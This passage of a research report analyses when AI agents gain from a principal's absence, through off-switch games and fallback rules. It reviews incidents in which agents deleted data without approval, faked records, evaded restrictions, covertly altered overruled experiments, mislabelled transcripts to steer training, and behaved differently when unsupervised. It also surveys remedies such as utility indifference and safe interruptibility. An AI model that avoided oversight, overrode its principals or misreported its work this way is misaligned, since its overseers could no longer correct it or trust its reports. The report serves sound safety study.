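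With contact, the agent expects 0.6 × (10 + b) − k. Without contact, it expects 2 + b. Its gain from the principal's absence is the difference:

(2 + b) − (6 + 0.6b − k) = 0.4 × (b − 10) + k.

The 0.4 appears because absence changes the outcome only when the principal would have refused. In those cases the agent gets its bonus but also counts the harm of 10, since it still cares about the principal. If the agent loses nothing by asking, it prefers the principal to be absent only if the bonus exceeds the harm, however likely the harm is.

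With b = 12 and free asking, the agent gains 0.8 from the principal's absence, while the principal loses 4. With b = 0, the agent also loses 4, so it prefers absence only if asking costs more than 4. At a moderate asking cost of k = 2, the agent prefers absence whenever the bonus is above 5.

The effect on the principal depends on who bears the burden of asking. If the principal bears it and it exceeds 4, they would rather not be asked, and an agent that avoids contact serves their interests. If asking lowers only the agent's training score, for example because training penalised delay, the principal still loses 4 each time the agent avoids contact.

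An agent with b = 12 would also disable its off switch if it could, since acting at once is worth 14 to it and asking is worth only 13.2, a difference of 0.8 again. Whenever the principal is away, a proceed rule therefore gives the agent exactly what it would have gained by disabling the switch. The agent gets this by following its instructions, so an auditor has much less to object to.

A stop rule removes this gain. Absence is now worth 0 to the agent, while contact is worth 13.2, so the agent has a strong reason to reach the principal. But if the agent would rather not do an approved task, the stop rule rewards absence. Suppose the task is long and the agent's objective penalizes computing time, so b is −12. If the principal approves, the agent does the task and gets 10 − 12 = −2. Contact is then worth 0.6 × −2 = −1.2, and the agent gains 1.2 if nobody answers.

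Such an agent might send its request at midnight and wait, which would look like caution. A proceed rule would help only if it required the agent to continue the task, because an agent allowed to use its own judgement would choose to do nothing.

When an absence is accidental, the principal also loses more under the stop rule (the full 6) than under the proceed rule (4). If the principal is out of reach for 10% of decisions, the average loss per decision is 0.6 under the stop rule and 0.4 under the proceed rule. But if the proceed rule leads the agent to raise the share of absences above 15%, the principal loses less under the stop rule.

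(An agent can also want too much contact. Benavoli and colleagues describe a "corporate" assistant that proposes whatever the human is most likely to approve, and point out that companies that charge by use earn more from frequent interaction. In the formula, k would be negative. Even if this assistant knew the human's preferences perfectly, it might suggest any improvement on the status quo instead of the best one.)

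### When the agent doubts its principal

An agent that expects its principal to make mistakes can gain from the principal's absence, even without a private bonus. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

If the principal gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 from acting as long as e is below 0.4. If the agent were 95% sure that the action was good, asking would be better only if e were below 0.05. When the possible benefit and harm are equal, as here, an agent that already leans towards acting should ask only if the principal is wrong less often than the agent would be.

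This is sensible if the agent's confidence is justified. But suppose the agent is 95% sure when the true probability is 60%, and the principal errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5, so it expects to gain 0.5 from the principal's absence. In fact, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 5, so the principal loses an average of 3 each time the agent decides alone, even though the agent means well.

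Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how sharply the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty in the robot raises the first term if the human tends to approve better actions more often. A stronger opinion in either direction raises the weight on the second term. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) later covered any pattern of beliefs and human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

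Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful when designers make it very unsure of itself. Its value to the human was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and encouraging it to wait reduced that value more when it had more actions to choose from.

They also assume that the human's response is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If there were others, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide. A purchasing agent, for example, can read the company's past orders. If these reliably showed what the owner would say, the agent would learn nothing by asking, and even a small drawback to asking would give it a reason to prefer the owner's absence.

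### When the principal cannot rank the options either

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot starts with a belief about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how the robot forms that belief. The human first sends the robot some preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes they like better. The robot uses these to estimate what a new option is worth compared with the status quo, then adopts the new option, does nothing or defers to the human.

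The main results still hold with this change. If the human never errs, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives. If the human sometimes errs at random, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, and one that is uncertain defers only in some cases. If asking carries any penalty, the certain robot won't defer even to a human who never errs.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while robots using any of three methods that track uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues compare the single estimate to the output of a standard neural network and conclude that designers shouldn't rely on such estimates. Designers could still give such an agent a rule that makes it ask, but the agent would have no reason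 of its own to ask, and some reason to avoid contact if it thinks the human errs.

In another version of the game, the human can't tell two options apart if their values differ by no more than a fixed limit. The human then picks neither, so Benavoli and colleagues represent the payoff from deferring as a set of two values, one for the new option and one for the status quo. They subtract a penalty from both because the human's answer was imprecise.

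Suppose the limit is 2, the penalty is 1 and the status quo is worth 0. The robot thinks the new option is probably a slight improvement:

| The new option is | Probability | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better (+10) | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly better (+1) | 60% | 1 | 0 or −1 |
| Much worse (−10) | 10% | −10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.6 | 3 or 2.4 |

Whether the robot should defer depends on how it compares the set of values for deferring with the single value of its best alternative. Benavoli and colleagues consider a strict test, in which even the lowest value in the set must be at least as high as the alternative's, and a lenient one, in which only the highest must be. Here the robot acts under the strict test, because the lowest value of deferring, 2.4, is below the alternative's 2.6, and defers under the lenient one. Without the penalty, deferring would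 be worth 3.6 or 3, and the robot would defer under both tests.

The penalty matters even more if the robot knows that the new option is worth 1. Acting is then worth 1 and deferring 0 or −1, so acting is better under either test. In general, a robot never defers if it knows both values and knows that the human couldn't tell the options apart. This follows directly from the penalty, whose size the game doesn't determine. The penalty could represent the time, whether trivial or considerable, that a principal wastes on a question they can't answer.

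If the robot is right, the principal loses little when it decides alone, because the values differ by no more than the limit. However, the result gives outsiders another reason to make options hard to tell apart. If an agent expects its principal to have as much trouble choosing as it does, it has less reason to ask and is more likely to use its fallback rule.

### Competing values

The options in the example would pass the small-improvement test, since raising the new option's value from 1 to 1.5 wouldn't settle the choice. But one of them is better and the human can't tell which, so they aren't quite incomparable in this report's sense. Benavoli and colleagues therefore also study a human with several competing values, for whom one option is better only if it is better by every one of those values.

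In Benavoli and colleagues' later paper, the human keeps the status quo unless the new option is better in this sense. They prove that if the human applies this rule without error, deferring is never dominated, meaning no other choice is better on every value. This result is weaker than the original one, because the fact that nothing dominates an option may not give a robot a reason to pick it.

Suppose a new supplier is certain to save a company money but equally likely to improve or damage its security. If the present supplier scores (0, 0) on cost and security, the new one will score either (4, 4) or (4, −4). If the company's agent switches without asking, the average result is (4, 0). If it asks, the company approves only the (4, 4) supplier, and the average is (2, 2). Acting is better for cost and asking is better for security, so the agent can't rank them and needs a fallback rule to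 decide whether to ask.

The company's own status quo rule also determines what happens after the agent asks, so an incumbent could still exploit that rule even if the agent reached the principal.

The later paper argues that assistants need to learn incomplete preferences to stay under human supervision. This argument depends on the problem of forced choices described earlier. Benavoli and colleagues model such choices by supposing that people combine their competing values using a weight that varies between occasions.

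Suppose the owner is choosing between the challenger (7, 6) and the incumbent (4, 7) from the previous section. The owner's weight on cost averages 0.3, but a quarter of the time it falls below 0.25, where the incumbent wins. An assistant that is certain the weight is 0.3 values the challenger at 6.3 and the incumbent at 6.1. It expects the owner to pick the incumbent a quarter of the time, so it values asking at 0.75 × 6.3 + 0.25 × 6.1 = 6.25. By its own estimate, it would do slightly better if the owner were away and it could pick the challenger itself.

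Benavoli and colleagues show that these apparent errors are larger when the options involve a sharper trade-off. The assistant may therefore trust the owner least when the owner's values conflict with each other, which is arguably when the owner's judgement matters most. If people could say that two options are incomparable, the assistant could learn the competing values separately and would no longer mistake the variation for error.

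This is a good reason to let people give that answer, but it doesn't show that an assistant trained on forced choices will always avoid its principal. The proof that it never defers applies to an assistant with no uncertainty. An uncertain one might still ask its principal. Benavoli and colleagues also assume that the assistant reasons by probability and maximises expected utility, and that the human reports their preferences honestly.

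### When the agent knows something its principal doesn't

In all of these games, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a robot with exactly the human's goals may then avoid asking, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

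| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running it has an average payoff of −1 for a person with version 1.0, who refuses, and +2 for a person with version 2.0, who approves. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the overall average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

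They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person answers as before, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal arrangement. It works because legacy code does little harm on the wrong version and the person can now infer from a question that the code is modern.

Suppose a fallback rule makes the assistant ask whenever it can reach the person and lets it proceed when it can't. If the assistant has legacy code, asking is worth −0.5, because the person refuses on version 1.0, where the code would have worked, and approves on version 2.0, where it fails. Proceeding is worth +1, so the assistant gains 1.5 from the person's absence, even though it wants exactly what the person wants. With modern code, it would lose 2.5 from the absence.

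If this assistant could influence when it was in contact, it would avoid contact only when it had legacy code. An auditor who compared its absences with what it stood to gain would see a pattern that suggests manipulation, even though the person would be better off. The auditor would have to know the payoffs to tell this assistant from one that avoided contact for its own ends.

The assistant can fix this by telling the person which code it has. The person can then approve the two combinations that work and refuse the others, which raises the average to 2 with the assistant always asking. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But a coding agent that has read thousands of files can't put all of them into a question, and partial communication can backfire. Garber and colleagues construct cases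 in which allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

Giving the person more information can also make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, then under the best arrangement the assistant runs one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, so the person still gains.

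These results are less alarming if the payoffs capture everything the person cares about, because the assistant then avoids asking only when doing so helps the person. Garber and colleagues reply that payoffs often leave something out. For instance, a person might want to approve every deletion on their computer, even if this sometimes leads to a worse result.

They also show that an assistant with the same goals as its principal may have a reason to keep the principal less informed. If the principal doesn't consider what the assistant's decision to ask reveals, which is probably common, extra information can lead the principal to worse decisions.

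Garber and colleagues keep several assumptions from the original game, including shared payoffs, free answers and a single decision. They also assume that both sides know the rules and probabilities, and leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differing beliefs undermine both the original guarantee and their own, and leave the problem to future work.

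### One decision and many

None of these games includes a move that makes the human unreachable. The nearest equivalent is disabling the off switch, which takes effect immediately and applies to only one decision. A real agent can often influence in advance whether the human will be reachable, for example by scheduling a job to run overnight, and may then make many decisions alone.

The agent with a bonus of 12 gains 0.8 from each absence under a proceed rule. If it expects to make 100 such decisions, it would give up as much as 80 to be out of contact for all of them. Benavoli and colleagues credit Thornley with a similar observation, that an agent may accept a loss now to manipulate its shutdown button later. A small gain per decision can therefore justify a lot of effort, unless designers cancel the gain.

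Repeated decisions also give the principal a record to examine, but the principal can't infer the agent's motive from the results alone. Under a proceed rule, an agent with no bonus and an agent with a bonus of 12 both act when they can't reach the principal, and about 40% of those actions turn out badly in either case. The principal would need to measure how often each agent is out of reach, because that is where the two differ.

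## What language-model agents have done when no one could approve

Language-model agents often act without approval, and there is some evidence that they make false reports when they object to the consequences of telling the truth. There is no documented case of an agent making its principal unreachable so that it could decide alone, partly because a question sent an hour too late is harder to notice than a deleted file.

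### Acting without approval

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it discloses, and METR picked its own cases because they were interesting, so the total doesn't show how often agents overstep. METR scores each incident for overreach and deception, but not for whether the agent could have reached the user.

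MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* describes a larger collection. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched more than 18,000 transcripts shared on X and found nearly 700 incidents of AI systems acting covertly or against their users' intentions. People are more likely to share a conversation when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't give a reliable rate either.

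*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents take unrequested actions, using 500 harmless tasks and about 7,500 runs across four agent products. A survey of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that agents in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took such actions much more often than agents in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Asking seems to help, although the products differ in other ways too. When the researchers removed the sentence that told the agent what it was allowed to do, Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

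People who are available to approve an agent's actions may not scrutinize them much. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts. As in the off-switch calculation, a user's absence changes the outcome only when the user would have refused, which here is at most 7% of the time. An agent that avoided these prompts would therefore mainly save time. The few refusals may still matter a lot, because Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction and another that tried to alter a live database.

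An agent can also act on an approval that no longer holds. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reviews 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five, the facts behind the approval had changed. Santos-Grueiro also tested five models. When nothing alerted them to a change, all five usually completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out the action check the approval again at that moment, instead of relying on the agent to do it.

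Newer models may also be less inclined to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on a public website, and the model got around its restrictions and published them there. Earlier models usually stopped at such restrictions and returned to the user, in effect following a stop rule that greater persistence weakened. OpenAI paused access to the model, then restored it with a monitor that can halt a session and alert the user.

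### Incidents that resemble exploitation

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. A similar failure probably explains why an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails in February 2026 from the inbox of Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's AI laboratory. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to delete. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) quotes her as telling it "don't take action until I tell you to". According to Security Boulevard's *Meta’s AI Safety Chief Couldn’t Stop Her Own Agent* (2026), her inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier conversation, and the instruction was lost. The agent kept deleting emails until she reached her computer and shut it down.

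The agent lost the instruction through a memory failure, and nothing suggests that it did so in order to delete emails. Yue was reachable the whole time. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop orders she sent from her phone, so there was probably a second failure.

An agent can appear to exceed its permissions when its user has misunderstood them. Mint (2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a technology reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. He had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but thought it would still check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said it would make the prompt clearer.

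In October 2026, a user really did stop responding to their agents. NDTV (2026) repeats an account that the user, a self-described AI researcher, posted on X. They had been ill and went to bed without telling the two OpenClaw agents on their laptop. Over the next six hours, the agents sent more than 60 messages, searched the user's files for contact details and tried to reach the emergency services, but had no way to make calls. If the account is accurate, the agents searched private files without permission, but to end the silence rather than take advantage of it. The user later gave them the ability to make calls.

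In *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vuppala describes an incident closer to the timber order. A workplace assistant could file requests for access to company systems. During a test, someone told it that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. It had caused neither the owner's absence nor the deadline. Without a comparison run in which the owner was in or the deadline was a month away, we can't know whether either fact mattered.

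*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling example from a simulation. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding from his investors a payment to himself. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors while he was away. He had already made his decision, so this was disobedience rather than a fallback, and a single run can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have done the same in his presence.

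In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the project lead overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. In 88 of the 240 runs, the agent blocked or changed the experiment without authorisation but told the team. It interfered covertly in another 12, 11 of which were runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Still, the results show that some agents will override a principal who is present, which makes it harder to attribute agents' behaviour to the principal's absence in cases where the principal was away.

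### Refusals are clearer than silence

Agents seem to obey an explicit refusal quite reliably. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents carried out none of 300 explicitly denied actions and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. In a larger set of 3,300 approved actions, they left 68 unfinished. Some actions went unfinished because the agent asked again about something the user had already approved, so these agents were, if anything, too cautious.

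*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice telling them not to proceed. Claude Code agents stopped even when their instructions said the owner had authorised the check, because they gave more weight to the notice. This is reassuring when the claim of approval is false, but it also means that whoever controls the notice can stop the agent, as some website owners did with Claude.

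The agents in both experiments received a clear refusal. The tasks in *Overeager Coding Agents* neither gave nor refused permission, and several products often overstepped. This suggests that leaving permission unstated is riskier than refusing it, but the tasks were different, and there seems to be no published experiment comparing the two conditions on the same task.

### Deadlines and pressure

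Researchers have studied how pressure affects agents more than they have studied what agents do when no approver can be reached. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule. Without urgency, an agent refused and explained that no permitted option existed, but under high pressure, agents in the same deadlock gradually came to treat the rule as negotiable. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses a similar design with six kinds of pressure, each at twelve levels, and ends a simulation when the agent uses a forbidden tool or no pressure levels remain.

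*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tests a situation closer to having an unreachable principal. An agent has to contact a limited audience while a manager sends messages such as "I need a serious number by end of day". The manager never gives the agent permission to contact anyone else, and answers its questions with one of five prepared evasions. Because the manager is available but never decides anything, the agent is in much the same position as if the manager were absent. The experiment varies the pressure from none to six increasingly urgent messages, but the manager doesn't give a real answer in any version, so it can't isolate the effect of getting one.

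A strong incentive can lead agents to break the law even when someone is available to approve their actions. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), agents had to meet a cost target that became stricter every ten periods and eventually fell below the legal minimum wage. Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to breaking the law in 90–100% of their decisions within a single phase. In a matched version where the target never fell below the legal minimum, the agents stayed fully compliant. An auditor watching for a gradual rise in violations would mostly have noticed too late. An agent could start exploiting a fallback rule just as abruptly if the rule's default action suddenly became much more valuable to it.

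### False claims

An agent could trigger a fallback rule by inventing a deadline, or avoid one by inventing an approval. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) looks for a related lie in customer-facing agents. It counts a claim as false if the agent invents a deadline or an approval step to avoid giving customers what the company owes them. The invented approval step would make the principal's decision seem necessary when it isn't.

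Agents have made false claims in real incidents, but usually about what they had done. METR found both overreach and elements of deception in 25 of its 44 cases, and judged that five could have fooled the user even on closer review. Huang describes a Replit coding agent that deleted 1,206 records from an investor's database, created about 4,000 fake ones, and falsely told him that the originals could not be recovered. The agent was trying to hide an action it had already taken without approval, not to get permission for a new one.

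Another experiment by Lynch and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that an agent's reports can depend on their consequences. They showed models transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant", and only the stated use of the label changed. When told that non-compliant transcripts would be used to train future models not to behave that way, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When told that compliant transcripts would be used this way instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

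This test separates manipulation from accident because only the consequence changed, while the transcripts stayed the same. Models from other companies mislabelled far less often, at rates between 1.1% and 14.4%, but the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models often treat as moral issues. Wrong labels were much less common when models had the option to decline, but Opus 4.8 still gave a wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

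An agent that has to report whether two options are incomparable, or whether its principal answered, is in a similar position, because its report determines what happens next. Nobody has shown that agents misreport those facts, but the experiment suggests that defining the trigger precisely would help. When Lynch and colleagues defined non-compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label.

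### Causing the absence

None of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue involved an agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased the record of what it had done. That is encouraging, but an agent can avoid its principal without doing either, for example by waiting until the principal has left to send a question. METR would have little reason to list this as an action clearly against the user's intention, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that agents don't do it.

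A product's instructions can also tell an agent that its principal is absent. *Proceed Without Asking*, by Milco, describes a passage in Claude Code's instructions stating that "The user is not watching in real time" and couldn't answer questions during a task. The passage told the agent to proceed with reversible actions and stop only for destructive ones or real changes of scope. The statement was false, because Milco was at the computer and had chosen to approve actions manually. This is one user's report, and the passage seems to appear only in some configurations. Still, an agent that follows such instructions doesn't need to cause its user's absence before acting without approval, because it has already been told that the user is absent.

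A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could tell an agent when its principal would leave, let it choose when to ask a question, and vary the default action taken if nobody answered. If the agent asked later in trials where the default action suited its objective, that would be evidence of manipulation. Repeating the test with a principal who never left would show how much of the delay was ordinary slowness.

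### How training could teach an agent to avoid its principal

An agent could learn this behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose a coding agent is trained on tasks where it must ask a simulated developer to approve its plan. The developer would reject 40% of the plans, and a rejection ends the task. The agent proposes a deadline for the answer and may carry out the plan if none arrives by then. It scores 1 for finishing the plan and 0 otherwise.

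The agent scores 0.6 when the developer answers and 1 when the developer doesn't. With a long deadline, the developer answers 90% of the time, so the agent's average score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. With a short deadline, the developer answers only 20% of the time, and the average rises to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.92. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behaviour more common, so the agent would learn to propose short deadlines. If the agent had to wait indefinitely for an answer and unfinished tasks scored 0, it would learn not to ask at all.

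This is a hypothesis. No one seems to have published an experiment in which a language-model agent was trained with some control over whether its principal could be reached, and companies keep the details of their training private. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses the more general concern that training may unintentionally reward an agent for evading oversight.

The closest experiments use small grids in which an agent moves from square to square. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, designed one where the agent can take a short route across a forbidden square or a longer route around it. A supervisor is present half the time, at random, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing the square only when the supervisor is there. The true score, which the agent never sees, always includes the penalty. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger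 Signals* (2026) gives these figures for the two routes:

| Route | Agent's score, supervisor present | Agent's score, supervisor absent | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Long | 41 | 41 | 41 |

The agent gains 6 points from the supervisor's absence, while the true score falls by 24.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models on this grid without explaining the goal or the penalty. All four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, so they weren't exploiting the supervisor's absence. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise the visible score. These models showed no gap between the visible and true scores before training, but one appeared as they learned.

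With the scores in the table, a model that always took the short route would average 32 visible points and 17 true ones. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, averaged about 40 and 25. It could have done this only by often taking the long route when the supervisor was present and the short route when the supervisor was absent. This suggests that training had taught the model to behave differently when it was unsupervised, though Çağatan and Zhao don't draw this conclusion, and they stopped the run before it had fully converged.

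In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent can remove its supervisor's control. The direct route crosses a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends, and a detour leads to a button that prevents this. An uninterrupted run scores 42 on the direct route and 38 with the detour. An interrupted agent loses a point for each of the 100 steps in an episode, so the direct route averages about −29, far below the detour's score. *Parenting* (2019) states that an agent rewarded simply for speed will learn to press the button.

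Language models haven't clearly done the same. In Çağatan and Zhao's version, one Qwen model had a high safety score because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked into it. The score is weak evidence of what the model would do if it understood the button.

Training can also reward good questions. In the coding example, suppose the agent scores 0 for finishing a plan the developer would have rejected, but can still score 1 by revising a plan after the developer rejects it. The average score is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 with the long deadline and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 with the short one, so the agent learns to wait for an answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) points out that current training doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. In its experiments, an agent rewarded for useful questions learned to ask better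 questions on new tasks and completed more of them.

A small penalty for asking needn't teach an agent to avoid asking either. *PACT* (2026) trains a robot's assistant with a reward of 1 for correctly acting without a question and −1 for failing to ask when it should have. A necessary question earns 1 minus a penalty c, and an unnecessary one earns −c. The assistant earns more on average by asking whenever the chance that a question is necessary exceeds (1 + c)/3, or about 37% if c is 0.1. This works only if the trainers can tell afterwards which questions were necessary, which is much easier for a household task than for a choice between incomparable options.

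*Parenting* instead gives the agent no training signal for anything it does unsupervised, so the agent can't learn to exploit the supervisor's absence. An agent trained with the supervisor present kept to the best route in 96 of 100 trials after the supervisor was removed, and walked into a wall in the other four.

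## Making an agent neutral about losing contact

An agent that gains from its principal's absence has a reason to cause it. Blocking every way of doing this is hard, because a useful agent needs messaging, web access and other tools it could misuse. *The shutdown problem*, an essay on keeping AI agents under control, therefore suggests working on their motives instead. The goal is to make the agent neutral about losing contact.

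Nearly all of this work is about shutdown, which differs from losing contact. An agent does nothing after a shutdown, but under a proceed rule it may work alone for hours after losing contact and then reconnect. People also shut agents down on purpose, so they want an agent not to interfere with the shutdown button. Principals rarely want to lose contact with their agents, and an outsider may cut the link.

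### Compensating the agent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before defecting. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's objective so that it valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on. It would then have no reason to interfere with the detonator, and nobody would need to understand the rest of its objective.

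Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. Adapted to lost contact, their formula works as follows. Let C be the agent's score for an outcome with contact, L its score for an outcome without contact, and a the action it takes beforehand. If the agent loses contact, its score becomes L + f(a), where

f(a) = E[C | contact; a] − E[L | no contact; a].

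E is the expected value. The compensation f(a) adds the value the agent would have expected with contact and subtracts the value it expects without contact.

The agents from the off-switch calculation show how this works. Under a proceed rule, the one with a private bonus of 12 gained 0.8 from its principal's absence, so its compensation is −0.8:

| Agent's bonus and fallback rule | With contact | Without contact | Compensation | Without contact, after compensation |
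|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, proceed rule | 13.2 | 14 | −0.8 | 13.2 |
| 12, stop rule | 13.2 | 0 | +13.2 | 13.2 |
| −12, stop rule | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| None, proceed rule | 6 | 2 | +4 | 6 |

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this kind of objective won't give up anything, however small, to change the chance that someone presses the button. The compensation depends only on what the agent did earlier, so it doesn't affect how the agent behaves after the button is pressed or, in the adapted version, after the link is lost.

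The two values have to match closely. If designers set the first agent's compensation at −0.7, the agent gains 0.1 from each absence, or 10 over a hundred decisions. Soares and colleagues accept that a near match may be enough when manipulation takes a lot of resources. But the right amount changes whenever the agent's prospects do. An agent that makes many decisions also needs separate compensation for every possible history, and there would be many histories if it lost and regained its link several times a day.

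### Losing contact when the news is bad

Soares and colleagues found a flaw in their own formula. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an expected score of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula values the unpressed case at 10 and adds enough compensation to raise the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore expects a score of 10 if it builds the arm, which gives it an incentive to have itself shut down after tails.

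The same flaw could do more damage in an agent made neutral about losing contact. Suppose a coding agent will learn at noon whether its changes passed their tests, and it arranges to go offline if they fail. Its objective would then score every outcome as if the tests had passed, and the developer would lose contact with it just when there was a problem to discuss.

Armstrong's original version compares only outcomes that share the same history up to the event, so a failed test would count against the agent with or without contact. But if the agent has made sure it goes offline after a failure, staying in contact has zero probability, and the calculation divides zero by zero. Armstrong warned about this and recommended tying the compensation to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. A network connection is a poor substitute because the agent can close it. Soares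 and colleagues suggest that the agent might reason about what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, but leave that to future work.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong change how an agent learns without changing its objective. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so outdoor work earns it only 0.5 on average. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owners value the outdoor work more.

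An agent is safely interruptible in their sense if, despite interruptions, it learns to do what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. During an interruption, different instructions temporarily control the agent, for example to move it back from a cliff. Early in training, the agent must sometimes ignore interruptions so that it can explore, but the chance that it obeys rises towards 100%.

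Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, is already safely interruptible, given enough exploration. It values each move by assuming that the agent will make the best possible move next, even if a person actually stopped it. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses the move the agent actually made, so interruptions lower its estimate of the value of going outside. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses a move drawn from the agent's own uninterrupted behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

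They leave open whether every algorithm can be fixed this easily. Leike and colleagues say that policy gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible unless modified. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers systems of several agents, where interruptions can change what a central server learns for all of them. A robotaxi company that trained its cars together would face that problem.

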